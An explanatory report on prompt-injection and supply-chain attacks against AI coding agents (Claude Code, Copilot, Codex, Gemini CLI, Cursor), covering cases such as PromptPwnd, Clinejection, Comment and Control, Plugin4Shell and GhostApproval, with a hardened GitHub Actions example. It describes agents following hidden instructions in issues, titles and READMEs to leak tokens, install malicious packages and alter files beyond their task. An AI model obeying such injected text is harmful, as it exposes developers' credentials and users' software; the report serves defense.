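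Since July, Anthropic has added network secrets, which, like the developer's GitHub login, stay outside the machine. The developer stores an API key with a list of hosts, and a proxy adds the key to matching requests after they leave the machine. The agent never receives the key, so it can't print or leak it, but it can still use it. If the key allows deleting customer records, an agent that follows injected text can delete them.

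Anthropic's default allowlist for a new environment covers package registries and many other services, including `*.amazonaws.com` and `storage.googleapis.com`, where anyone can rent storage. The list would block an attacker's own domain, but it may not block a storage bucket the attacker controls.

Setting network access to "None" closes those routes but leaves several others open. GitHub traffic and connectors still work because they take separate paths, so a developer who wants to stop an agent from posting to Slack has to remove the Slack connector. Requests to the hosts listed for network secrets also still work. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's connection to the Anthropic API may let data leave too.

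### A stolen token and a poisoned alert

Suppose a company's monitoring tool starts a routine whenever a website produces too many errors. The agent has a saved prompt to investigate the alert it receives, find the commit that caused the problem and open a draft pull request. The developer has left Slack and Google Drive connected and uses the default network setting.

The monitoring tool holds a token for this one routine and sends it with the alert, which can be up to 65,536 characters of free text. The harness puts the text in a block labelled as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says to.

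The label can't remove the risk, because the alert is useless if the agent ignores it. Telling the agent to "investigate this alert" is safer than telling it to "do what this alert says", but the model still has to distinguish a description of a fault from an instruction about how to fix it. Tenet's fake Sentry errors exploited the difficulty of making that distinction.

Someone who steals the token can write the whole alert. According to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*, they can't read the account's data or start any other routine. They can start this one up to 30 times an hour, and every run counts against the developer's subscription. If they use up the hourly limit, the endpoint also rejects the monitoring tool's real alerts.

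A website visitor without the token may still be able to cause an error that contains text of their choice. They control only the text that the alert quotes from the error, and they have to cause enough errors to trigger the alert. Once that text reaches the agent, it can do the same kind of damage as text sent by someone who stole the token.

| Situation | Thief with the token | Visitor who influences the alert |
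|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Up to 30 times an hour | Only by causing an alert |
| Injection works, with the default settings | Reads and writes in Slack and Drive as the developer, and changes code | The same |
| Injection works, with connectors removed | Changes code and contacts allowlisted sites | The same |
| Injection works, with connectors removed and network access at "None" | Changes code | The same |
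| The developer regenerates the token | Loses access | Not affected |

The three middle rows apply only if the model follows the text and the classifier allows the resulting actions. Even in the strictest of them, the agent can push a branch to GitHub. If the repository is public, anyone can read that branch, so the agent could use it to leak a password from an environment variable. In a private repository, the main danger is a "fix" containing a deliberate flaw that the person reviewing the draft has to catch.

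This task needs neither Slack nor Drive, so removing them has little effect. Turning off the network is a harder choice because packages then fail to install, and the agent may be unable to run the tests. Sending only an alert number wouldn't help much if the agent then looked up a record that contained the visitor's words.

Neither change stops a thief from starting runs. The developer might not notice these runs, because the run history marks any session that ends without a reported failure as "Succeeded", whatever the agent did. Duplicate runs can also have a harmless cause, since each accepted request starts a new session and a monitoring tool that retries a request may start two.

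OpenAI offers a similar trigger for ChatGPT workspace agents, which OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* describes, though these are separate from Codex cloud tasks.

### Copilot: who assigned the issue, and who wrote it

A maintainer can start GitHub's Copilot cloud agent by assigning it an issue in a repository. The agent then writes the code and opens a pull request. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that only people with write access to the repository can start this work. Copilot can push only to branches that begin with `copilot/`, and the person who requested the change can't approve the pull request. The project's GitHub Actions workflows don't run until someone with write access approves them.

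These limits are stricter than a routine's current branch default, but the first one checks only who assigned the issue, and in a public repository a stranger may have written it. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan describes an attack in which an outsider files a plausible feature request and a maintainer assigns it to Copilot. Instructions hidden in the request lead the agent to add a flaw to the project's build workflow, which the outsider can trigger from their own account.

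At the time of assignment, the malicious text was invisible even in the raw issue that GitHub's API returned, so the maintainer couldn't have prevented this by reading more carefully. Khan classes part of the problem as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, meaning that what the agent used could differ from what the maintainer had checked.

Copilot automations start the agent without a maintainer assigning it a task. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced them in June, with triggers for schedules, new issues and pull requests. The automation's creator writes the prompt once and chooses which tools the agent may use, such as one that changes issue labels. In August, GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) added a trigger for comments that contain specified text.

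GitHub offers automations only in private and internal repositories, which excludes the general public. A repository setting also restricts triggers to people with write access, but administrators can turn it off. If they do, anyone who can open an issue may be able to start the agent and supply its input in one step.

The credential that starts Copilot can allow much more than a routine's token does. To hand work to Copilot from one of GitHub's agentic workflows, a developer must supply a personal access token, according to GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent*. The token needs permission to write code, issues and pull requests, so a thief could use it to change the repository without going through an agent.

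### Codex, Cursor and Slack

According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts in Codex cloud tasks have full internet access, but Codex turns it off by default before the agent starts. The setup script can install packages for the agent to use offline, which avoids the choice between testing and isolation in the alert example. A malicious package could still contact its author during setup.

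Cursor has looser defaults. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* says that its cloud agents run every terminal command automatically and have internet access unless someone restricts it. Each agent works in an isolated virtual machine, which protects the developer's laptop. But that machine also contains the repository's code, which an agent that follows injected text could send to any website.

| Product | Internet access for the agent by default | What a user or administrator can change |
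|---|---|---|
| Claude Code routines | Allowlisted sites, plus connectors and GitHub | Allow no sites, chosen sites or all sites, and remove connectors |
| Copilot cloud agent | Restricted by a firewall | Adjust the firewall or turn it off |
| Codex cloud tasks | Off after setup | Allow chosen domains and request methods |
| Cursor cloud agents | On | Restrict domains for users, teams or saved environments |

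Cursor also differs in how it credits commits. When a person starts an agent, Cursor tries to list them as a co-author of each commit. Automations run under service accounts, which are accounts for software, and Cursor doesn't add a co-author to their commits. A reviewer won't mistake the change for a colleague's own work, but can't tell from the commit whom to ask about it.

In Slack channels that use Claude Tag, Anthropic's Slack product for organizations, the agent works under an identity that the whole organization shares. A person who mentions Claude there may be able to use access that their own accounts lack, so the organization has to limit that identity to what everyone in the channel should be able to reach. Claude Tag sessions also don't receive the managed settings that Anthropic's servers deliver to other cloud sessions, so a company can't rely on a hook in those settings to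 block certain commands in Claude Tag sessions.

### When an agent's reply starts something else

Claude Code's auto-fix feature watches a pull request from the cloud. When a check fails or a reviewer leaves a comment, the agent investigates and pushes a fix if it finds a clear one. It asks the developer about ambiguous or architecturally significant requests.

The agent may also reply to the reviewer from the developer's GitHub account. Anthropic labels the reply as coming from Claude Code, but other software may check only the account or the text. Some teams use tools such as Atlantis, which changes cloud infrastructure in response to comments on pull requests. A reviewer who isn't allowed to run Atlantis commands might get the agent to post one from the account of a developer who is. Anthropic advises teams to consider disabling auto-fix in repositories where a comment can deploy infrastructure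 or run privileged operations.

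## What goes wrong when issues and pull requests trigger an agent in a build pipeline?

Many projects run an agent inside their build pipeline, the automation that tests and publishes their software. Strangers can often send text to the agent by opening an issue or pull request, and the agent may run in the same pipeline that holds the credentials for publishing releases.

On GitHub, most build pipelines use GitHub Actions. A project keeps workflow files in its repository, and each file names an event and a series of steps. When the event happens, GitHub starts a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, to run the steps. A step can be a shell command or an "action", a packaged step that someone else has published. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published an action that runs its own agent without an interactive session.

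A runner can hold two kinds of credential. GitHub gives each run a temporary repository token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and the workflow file sets its permissions. The project can also store secrets with GitHub, such as a cloud login or a key for publishing packages, which the workflow passes to the steps that need them.

### How a stranger becomes a sender

Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue in a public repository. If a workflow runs an agent on each new issue, whoever opens an issue starts the agent, and the workflow usually pastes the title and body into the prompt. An outsider may then be able to run code in the pipeline by writing a sentence in an issue, whereas before agents they typically had to contribute code or take over a maintainer's account.

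Pull requests have more protection. By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to workflows that run on a pull request from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository), as diyhaven858's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes. But an agent needs at least an API key for its model, so some projects use the `pull_request_target` trigger instead, which does supply secrets.

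By default, the Claude Code and Codex actions run only if the person who triggered the workflow has write access to the repository. A project can remove this restriction for everyone with one setting, which Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, calls extremely dangerous for the Claude action. In his tests, an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always leak a privileged GitHub token, even if the workflow didn't paste the issue into the prompt, because Claude fetched the text itself. For the same attack to work with Codex, the project would also have to weaken a second setting, which by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner.

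### PromptPwnd

Daelman's employer, the security company Aikido, gave the name PromptPwnd to this combination of untrusted text, an agent and a powerful token. BeyondMachines (2025) published an advisory about it on December 6.

Daelman's main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. A workflow there used Gemini to triage new issues. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access to the repository. The workflow limited the agent to `echo` and commands to view, comment on and edit issues, but it could still publish text by editing a public issue. Daelman filed an issue with hidden instructions, and the agent replaced the issue's body with the API key and the GitHub token.

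Google's workflow put the title and body into environment variables, which stops the shell from running them as commands. This doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the model still receives the same text.

Daelman ran the test in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido, which sells a scanner for the problem, says the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it doesn't name them and has confirmed a working attack for only some of the workflows. Its claim to have found one of the first verified cases, which CyberScoop attributes to Daelman, refers to a flaw in real workflows, not a theft by an outsider.

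### Clinejection

The theft came soon afterwards and involved Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude on every new issue. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and Claude could run shell commands.

The workflow's direct authority was limited. Its GitHub token could read the code and edit issues, and the only secret it held was an Anthropic API key. Khan, in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could still get from there to Cline's releases:

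1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that looks like a tool error and asks Claude to install a helper package.
2. Claude installs the package, which runs an install script that Claude hasn't read.
3. The script replaces files in the repository's build cache, which workflows share to avoid downloading the same packages repeatedly.
4. That night, the workflow that publishes Cline's test releases loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code.
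5. The code steals the tokens that publish Cline to npm and to two marketplaces for editor extensions.

Any workflow on the default branch can write to that cache, even if its file never mentions caching. In November 2025, GitHub changed how it clears full caches, which also made replacing entries much faster. Using separate tokens for test releases didn't help Cline, because the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension, and on npm both kinds of release used the same package.

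Khan tested only the injection, in a copy of the repository with his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He reported the flaw on January 1 and tried several more times to reach Cline before publishing on February 9.

In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) says the team removed the workflow within 30 minutes of Khan's post. But when the team replaced its publishing tokens, it deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token still worked, although the management page the team checked showed no active tokens. On February 10, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have valid credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything.

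On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent described earlier. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of affected developers is probably lower, since build servers and mirrors download packages too. Cline found no unauthorized releases of its editor extensions.

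A researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low, partly because installing OpenClaw doesn't start its gateway. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware, which would have run with each developer's permissions.

Cline has confirmed the later part of the chain, from the exposed token to the published package. The evidence for the earlier part is less direct. Khan found failed nightly runs between January 31 and February 3 that matched traces left by his own cache-poisoning tool, but he couldn't tell whether the intruder had come in through the issue workflow. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the attack, concludes that the intruder found Khan's public test before he published his account, then got in through that workflow.

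Cline hasn't brought back the triage agent. It also stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived npm token with credentials issued for each workflow run.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, described an attack he called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The name is a pun on "command and control", the connection through which malware receives orders. GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen credentials, so the attacker didn't need their own server.

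In the Claude case, the instructions were in the title of a pull request, and the action posted its own API key as a comment. According to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster, Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid a $100 bounty. Anthropic said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It also expanded its security guidance and blocked `ps`, a command that lists running processes and can show their environment variables.

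Blocking one command leaves an agent other ways to read the same data. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code's action could still expose a workflow's secrets when it read untrusted GitHub content. Trackr's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* traces this to the file-reading tool, which Claude Code hadn't confined as it had shell commands. Version 2.1.128 fixed the problem.

Copilot had more layers of defense. GitHub removed credentials from the agent's environment, scanned its output for secrets and put it behind a firewall, but Guan got past all three, according to another ThreatCluster article. A firewall is inherently weak here because the agent must be able to connect to GitHub to post there. OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists no known criminal use of the attack.

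### When the gate itself fails

A project could also be exposed without letting everyone trigger the agent. In June 2026, GMO Flatt Security showed that the Claude action didn't fully check who had triggered it. When someone mentions Claude in a comment, the action checks with GitHub whether the account belongs to a person. It didn't do this when a workflow started Claude with a prepared prompt, which left a way around the write-access requirement. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.8.

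RyotaK, the researcher who found it, also showed how an attacker could use a weak token to get a stronger one. According to Tenki, the attacker first uses a workflow open to everyone to steal a token that can only edit issues. They then wait for a trusted user to start a more privileged workflow on an issue, and edit that issue before Claude reads it. The gate has approved the trusted user, but Claude reads the attacker's text. Even a token that can only edit issues may therefore help an attacker take over the repository.

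### Novee's five flaws

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, where the agents ran with their default configurations. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* notes that other organizations could be exposed too, because the vendors shipped similar defaults to customers.

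| Product | Assumption in the harness | Why it failed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An approved git command without suspicious characters is safe | Git has an option that runs another program | Anthropic removed general shell access from the default tools |
| Claude Code | Read-only commands need no approval | Some could read files outside the project, including those with credentials | Anthropic closed the log that published the results |
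| Claude Code | Fetching pages from well-known sites gives nothing away | The choice of pages could spell out a secret | Anthropic patched it |
| Gemini CLI | Removing secrets from the agent's environment puts them out of reach | The process that started the agent still held them | Google redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust |
| Codex | An agent that only classifies an issue can't influence the next step | It could write to `AGENTS.md`, which the next agent loaded as instructions | OpenAI separated the jobs and protected the file |

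Anthropic patched Claude Code several times as Meged found new attack routes, and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. Meged rated the Gemini flaw's severity at about 10 out of 10. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and a successful attack gave the attacker write access to the Gemini CLI repository.

Meged attributes these flaws to the harness because an agent that triages issues has to read what strangers write. Ordinary code determines what the agent can do after reading it, by classifying commands as read-only and sites as safe. In each case, one part of the harness labelled something safe, and another part with more authority relied on that label.

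In the Codex attack, OpenAI's workflow checked the first agent's classification of the issue, and the classification was correct. But the workflow didn't check a file that contained the attacker's instructions, and the second agent, which held a GitHub token, followed them.

A model that always resisted prompt injection would have stopped all five attacks at the start, but a vendor can't patch a model to do this the way it can add a missing check.

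### Which attacks reached users

Clinejection is the only one of these cases known to have reached users.

| Case | Where the researchers tested it | Known harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd | A private copy of Google's repository, with test credentials | None reported |
| Clinejection | A copy of Cline's repository | About 4,000 downloads of an unauthorized release |
| Comment and Control | A demonstration repository, in the Claude case | None reported |
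| Novee's findings | The vendors' own repositories | No widespread attacks confirmed at the time, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* |

This record doesn't show that attacks are rare, because a runner usually disappears after its job and a stolen key leaves few traces until someone uses it. Cline didn't learn that its npm token was still valid until an attacker had published a package with it.

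### Repairing one workflow

This workflow labels new issues and has much the same weaknesses as Cline's:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
jobs:
  triage:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
        with:
          allowed_non_write_users: "*"
          claude_args: --allowedTools "Bash,Read,WebFetch"
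          github_token: ${{ github.token }}
          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.TRIAGE_KEY }}
          prompt: |
            Label this issue as a bug, feature or question.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Body: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
```

A stranger can start it, supply part of the prompt, and direct an agent that has a shell, web access and a token for editing issues. The repaired version splits the work into two jobs:

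```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [labeled]
permissions: {}
jobs:
  classify:
    if: github.event.label.name == 'ready-for-triage'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    outputs:
      answer: ${{ steps.agent.outputs.answer }}
    steps:
      - run: npm install -g @anthropic-ai/claude-code@2.1.283
      - id: agent
        env:
          ANTHROPIC_API_KEY: ${{ secrets.TRIAGE_ONLY_KEY }}
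          TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
          BODY: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
        run: |
          answer=$(printf '%s\n' "$TITLE" "$BODY" |
            claude --bare --tools "" -p "Reply with one lowercase word: bug, feature or question." |
            tr -cd 'a-z' | head -c 20)
          echo "answer=$answer" >> "$GITHUB_OUTPUT"
  apply-label:
    needs: classify
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
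    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - env:
          ANSWER: ${{ needs.classify.outputs.answer }}
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        run: |
          case "$ANSWER" in
            bug|feature|question) gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$ANSWER" ;;
            *) echo "Unexpected answer. No label added." ;;
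          esac
```

The agent now reads the issue and returns one word. The second job, which has no agent, adds a label only if that word is one of the three allowed words.

| Change | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer adds a label to start the run | Strangers starting the agent and spending the API budget | Someone has to look at each issue first |
| The text comes from the event, not from a later request to GitHub | An edit between the trigger and the agent's reading | The agent misses later corrections |
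| The agent has no tools | Shell commands, reading credentials and altering the build cache | The agent can't search the code or look for duplicate issues |
| The first job's token is read-only | Changes to issues or code with that token | The workflow needs a second job |
| The only secret is a key for this task | Theft of publishing or cloud credentials | The team has another key to manage |
| A separate job checks the answer | Posting text of the attacker's choice | The agent can't write a helpful reply |

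Requiring a maintainer's label does not fully protect the agent. GitHub lets a project's issue templates add labels automatically, so if a template adds `ready-for-triage`, strangers can start the agent again. A maintainer may also label an issue without noticing hidden text in it. The other changes limit what that text can do, but a stranger might still get the wrong label on their issue.

The workflow can't remove every secret, because Claude Code needs an API key to call the model and holds it while it runs. The agent has no tool that can read the key, but if a flaw in the harness exposed it, a spending limit on the key would reduce the loss.

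The two jobs run on separate machines and share only the answer. Two steps in one job would share a folder, which is how the attacker's instructions reached the second agent in OpenAI's workflow.

If a team later gives this agent a shell, that would let attackers use the cache again, even if the agent's token is read-only. Khan therefore recommends that release workflows not load caches at all, which makes builds a few minutes slower. He also recommends publishing test releases under a separate identity, so that someone who steals a token from a nightly build can't use it to publish to ordinary users.

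This design suits labelling because a program can check the answer against a short list of labels. An agent that reviews pull requests has to read code and write free text, and a script can't reliably detect a disguised password in that text. For reviews, the team can keep every valuable credential off the runner and have a person read each review before the workflow posts it.

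## How do project files and plugins instruct an agent before the first prompt?

A developer who clones a repository also downloads any files in it that instruct coding agents. Teams include these files so that everyone's agent follows the same conventions and connects to the same tools. Anyone who can change the repository can change these files, and some of the files can start a program on a developer's laptop before the developer types anything.

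### Files for the model and files for the harness

The model reads some of these files as text, including `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and Cursor's rules files. It also reads skills, which are folders of instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing a release. Each folder has a main file called `SKILL.md`. Hostile text in any of these files does harm only if the model follows it, and the resulting actions must still pass the session's permission checks.

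The harness acts on other files itself, including those that define hooks. This entry in a project's Claude Code settings, for example, runs a script whenever a session starts:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "SessionStart": [
      { "hooks": [{ "type": "command", "command": "./scripts/setup.sh" }] }
    ]
  }
}
```

The definition of a local MCP server also contains a command, because the harness has to start the server as a program on the developer's machine. The model doesn't choose whether to run either command, so training it to resist prompt injection makes no difference here.

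A skill can both instruct the model and run commands. It may contain commands whose output becomes part of its text, and Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) notes that the harness can run them before the model sees the resulting text.

| In the project | What acts on it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, rules | The model | With the first prompt |
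| The text of a skill | The model | When the agent uses the skill |
| Commands embedded in a skill | The harness | Just before the model reads the skill |
| Hooks | The harness | At set points, including the start of a session |
| Local MCP server definitions | The harness | At the start of a session |
| Environment variables in settings | The harness and programs it starts | From the start of a session |

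### What happens before the first prompt

Suppose a recruiter sends a developer a project to debug for a job interview, and the developer starts an agent in its folder. In Claude Code and Codex, the order is roughly this:

1. The harness asks whether the developer trusts the folder.
2. If the answer is yes, the harness applies the project's settings, starts its local MCP servers and runs its session-start hooks. It may ask a second question about some of these. Claude Code normally asks about MCP servers, and Codex asks about hooks.
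3. The developer types a prompt.
4. The harness sends the prompt to the model, along with the project's instruction file.
5. If the agent uses a skill, the harness runs any embedded commands and adds the skill's text to the conversation.

The recruiter's code can therefore run at step 2, before the model has produced any output. Criminals have already used similar attacks. Microsoft described a campaign called Contagious Interview, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran a task defined in the project. Datadog Security Labs cites another case, in which three malicious npm packages added session-start hooks for Claude Code that ran each time a developer reopened an affected project.

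### Datadog's tests of Codex and Claude Code

In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs published tests of what a project can run after the developer trusts it but before the first prompt. Datadog found a route in both products that needed neither a response from the model nor approval of a shell command.

Codex had already tightened its rules for hooks. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading them from untrusted projects. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has computed a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the developer has reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a review screen at startup. Hooks set through an organization's managed configuration don't need this review.

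A changed definition needs a new review, but the hash doesn't cover the files the definition refers to. If a hook runs `./scripts/setup.sh`, someone can rewrite that script without triggering a new review.

Datadog's researchers bypassed the review by using an MCP server instead of a hook. A Codex project can define a local server in `.codex/config.toml`, including the program to run and its arguments. When the researchers opened their trusted test project, Codex started the program immediately, without the agent having to call the server.

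Claude Code doesn't have the same review step for hooks, but Datadog looked for a method that a developer checking hooks and skills would miss. A project's settings can change `PATH`, the list of folders where the system looks for programs. Claude Code runs git at startup to learn about the repository, and Datadog's settings made it find a program named `git` inside the project first. That program could pass the request to the real git, so the session continued as usual.

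Blocking changes to `PATH` would stop this version of the attack, but other environment variables can make Bash, Node.js or Python load code when they start. Datadog, which is developing a product that monitors coding agents, advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

### Check Point's three flaws in Claude Code

In both of Datadog's tests, the developer had at least agreed to trust the folder. *Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point, describes three earlier flaws in Claude Code, two of which took effect before the developer could answer whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed all three before publication.

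| What the project's settings contained | What Claude Code did | Before or after trust | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session-start hook | Ran the command with no further prompt | After | A clearer warning, August 2025 |
| Automatic approval of the project's own MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | Started the attacker's program | Before | Servers wait for the user's approval, September 2025 |
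| A different address for requests to the model (CVE-2026-21852) | Sent the user's API key to that address | Before | No requests until the user trusts the folder, December 2025 |

According to the original trust dialog, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". The researchers took this to mean that another prompt would appear before a command ran. They tested this with a hook that opened Calculator, and it ran as soon as they agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic's fix made the warning clearer but didn't stop hooks from running once the user trusted the folder.

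The MCP flaw was worse because the project's files could contain the approval that the developer was supposed to give. In that test, Calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before anyone had answered it.

ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists a severity score of 8.7 for each of the flaws that let attackers run commands and 5.3 for the flaw that leaked API keys. The lower score may understate the damage to a team. An API key can belong to a workspace where several developers share files, and a thief with one key could delete those files or add to them. Anthropic's API doesn't allow users to download uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to make a copy they could download.

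Similar problems kept appearing after these fixes. In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* described how a cloned repository could run code outside a sandbox in Claude Code after one keypress, or with none on a build server. The attack combined a regression in the trust dialog with inconsistent rules about which settings a project may control. Adversa AI also reported one-click attacks on Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot. In June, *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) reported attacks on Cursor's command-line tool, Amazon's Kiro, the Codex desktop app and Gemini CLI that could start when someone opened a project or interacted with AI-generated content.

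A folder's contents can also change after a developer trusts it. A developer who trusts a project in January may pull a colleague's changes in March, including a new hook or environment setting. Donenfeld and Vanunu warn that a malicious pull request could hide such a change among ordinary code, because reviewers tend to treat configuration as information about the project rather than code that will run.

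### Plugins keep bringing new instructions

A plugin packages skills, hooks and MCP server definitions so that a developer can install them together. Developers usually find plugins through a marketplace, a catalog that lists where to download each one. Claude Code and Codex update installed plugins in the background by default, so whoever controls a plugin can keep sending the agent new instructions long after the developer installed it. The agent also has access to the developer's files and credentials.

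Some parts of a plugin can change without an update. Red Hat (2026) notes that the operator of a remote MCP server can change what it returns without a commit for anyone to review. A skill can also tell the agent to read a web page, which the page's owner can rewrite after a security scanner has approved the skill. Scanners are also not very consistent. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of all the problems they flagged.

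In August, Zenity Labs described an attack campaign on skills.sh, a public registry of agent skills run by the hosting company Vercel. Attackers uploaded copies of genuine skills under similar names, waited for people to install them, and then changed them to steal credentials. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, one group of these skills had over 1.7 million installs. That figure counts downloads, and Zenity warns against treating it as a count of victims.

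The security company AIR also says that a malicious skill it built as a test reached over 26,000 agents, and that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. The Next Web advises caution about the 26,000 figure because it comes from AIR alone, and AIR is launching its own skill marketplace. The Zenity campaign is better evidence that attackers use this method.

### Plugin4Shell

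A marketplace can stop a plugin from changing after review by pinning it to one commit, a saved snapshot of the code in git. Each commit has a 40-character hash, and the agent should install only the snapshot with the pinned hash. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't check whether they had installed that snapshot.

The cause was an ambiguity in git, which allows a branch (a named line of development) to have a name that looks exactly like a commit's hash. If a repository's owner made such a branch the default, git could select it when the agent asked for the commit. The agent then installed whatever code was on the branch and reported that it had installed the pinned version. A variant in Gemini CLI relied on a different ambiguous name. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the missing check as a single line of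 code that compares the commit on disk with the pin and stops if they differ.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because it can reach a plugin the developer has already installed, but several things have to be true:

- The attacker controls the plugin's repository. They may have written the plugin, stolen a maintainer's account or taken over an abandoned project.
- For Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the service that hosts the repository allows branch names that look like hashes. GitHub doesn't, but Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers do. This restriction doesn't protect Gemini CLI.
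- The agent installs the plugin or updates it. For an update that needs no click, the marketplace has to publish a new pin and the agent has to update in the background.

AIR's headline refers to millions of affected agents, but given these conditions, that is probably closer to the number of people who used vulnerable software than to the number an attacker could have reached. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, although Check Point had described its own findings as a supply-chain risk seven months earlier.

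AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27.

| Product | Fix | What the vendor has said |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None found | GitHub says its platform blocks branch names that imitate hashes |
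| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product and directs users to Antigravity |

GitHub's answer covers plugins hosted on GitHub. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's documentation says changes to a repository's branches don't affect a pinned Copilot plugin, but that was not true for those other hosts.

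Google's response leaves existing Gemini CLI installations vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* notes that Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system that the attack defeats. That rules out this bypass but doesn't by itself prevent a plugin's owner from changing its code.

A marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent running on the developer's machine determines which code a pin refers to. It could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would exclude other hosts the agents officially support and still wouldn't help Gemini CLI users.

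### GhostApproval and the settings file

A malicious project may also try to change files outside its own folder, as in the symbolic-link attack from the earlier discussion of approval prompts. In the test project for Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, the README contained instructions for the agent to edit `project_settings.json`, which was actually a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine.

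The trick worked in six products, and in three of them the developer didn't get a real chance to refuse.

| Product | What the developer saw | Status in July |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the agent had changed the file | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the agent had changed the file | No fix reported |
| Augment | No prompt | No fix reported |
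| Cursor | A prompt with the name of the link | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the name of the link | Fixed |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the name of the link | Disputed, but newer versions show a warning |

Augment also followed links when it read files. When the researchers asked whether the project contained any AWS keys, Augment opened a linked file of fake credentials outside the project and displayed its contents in the chat. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported no evidence that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack.

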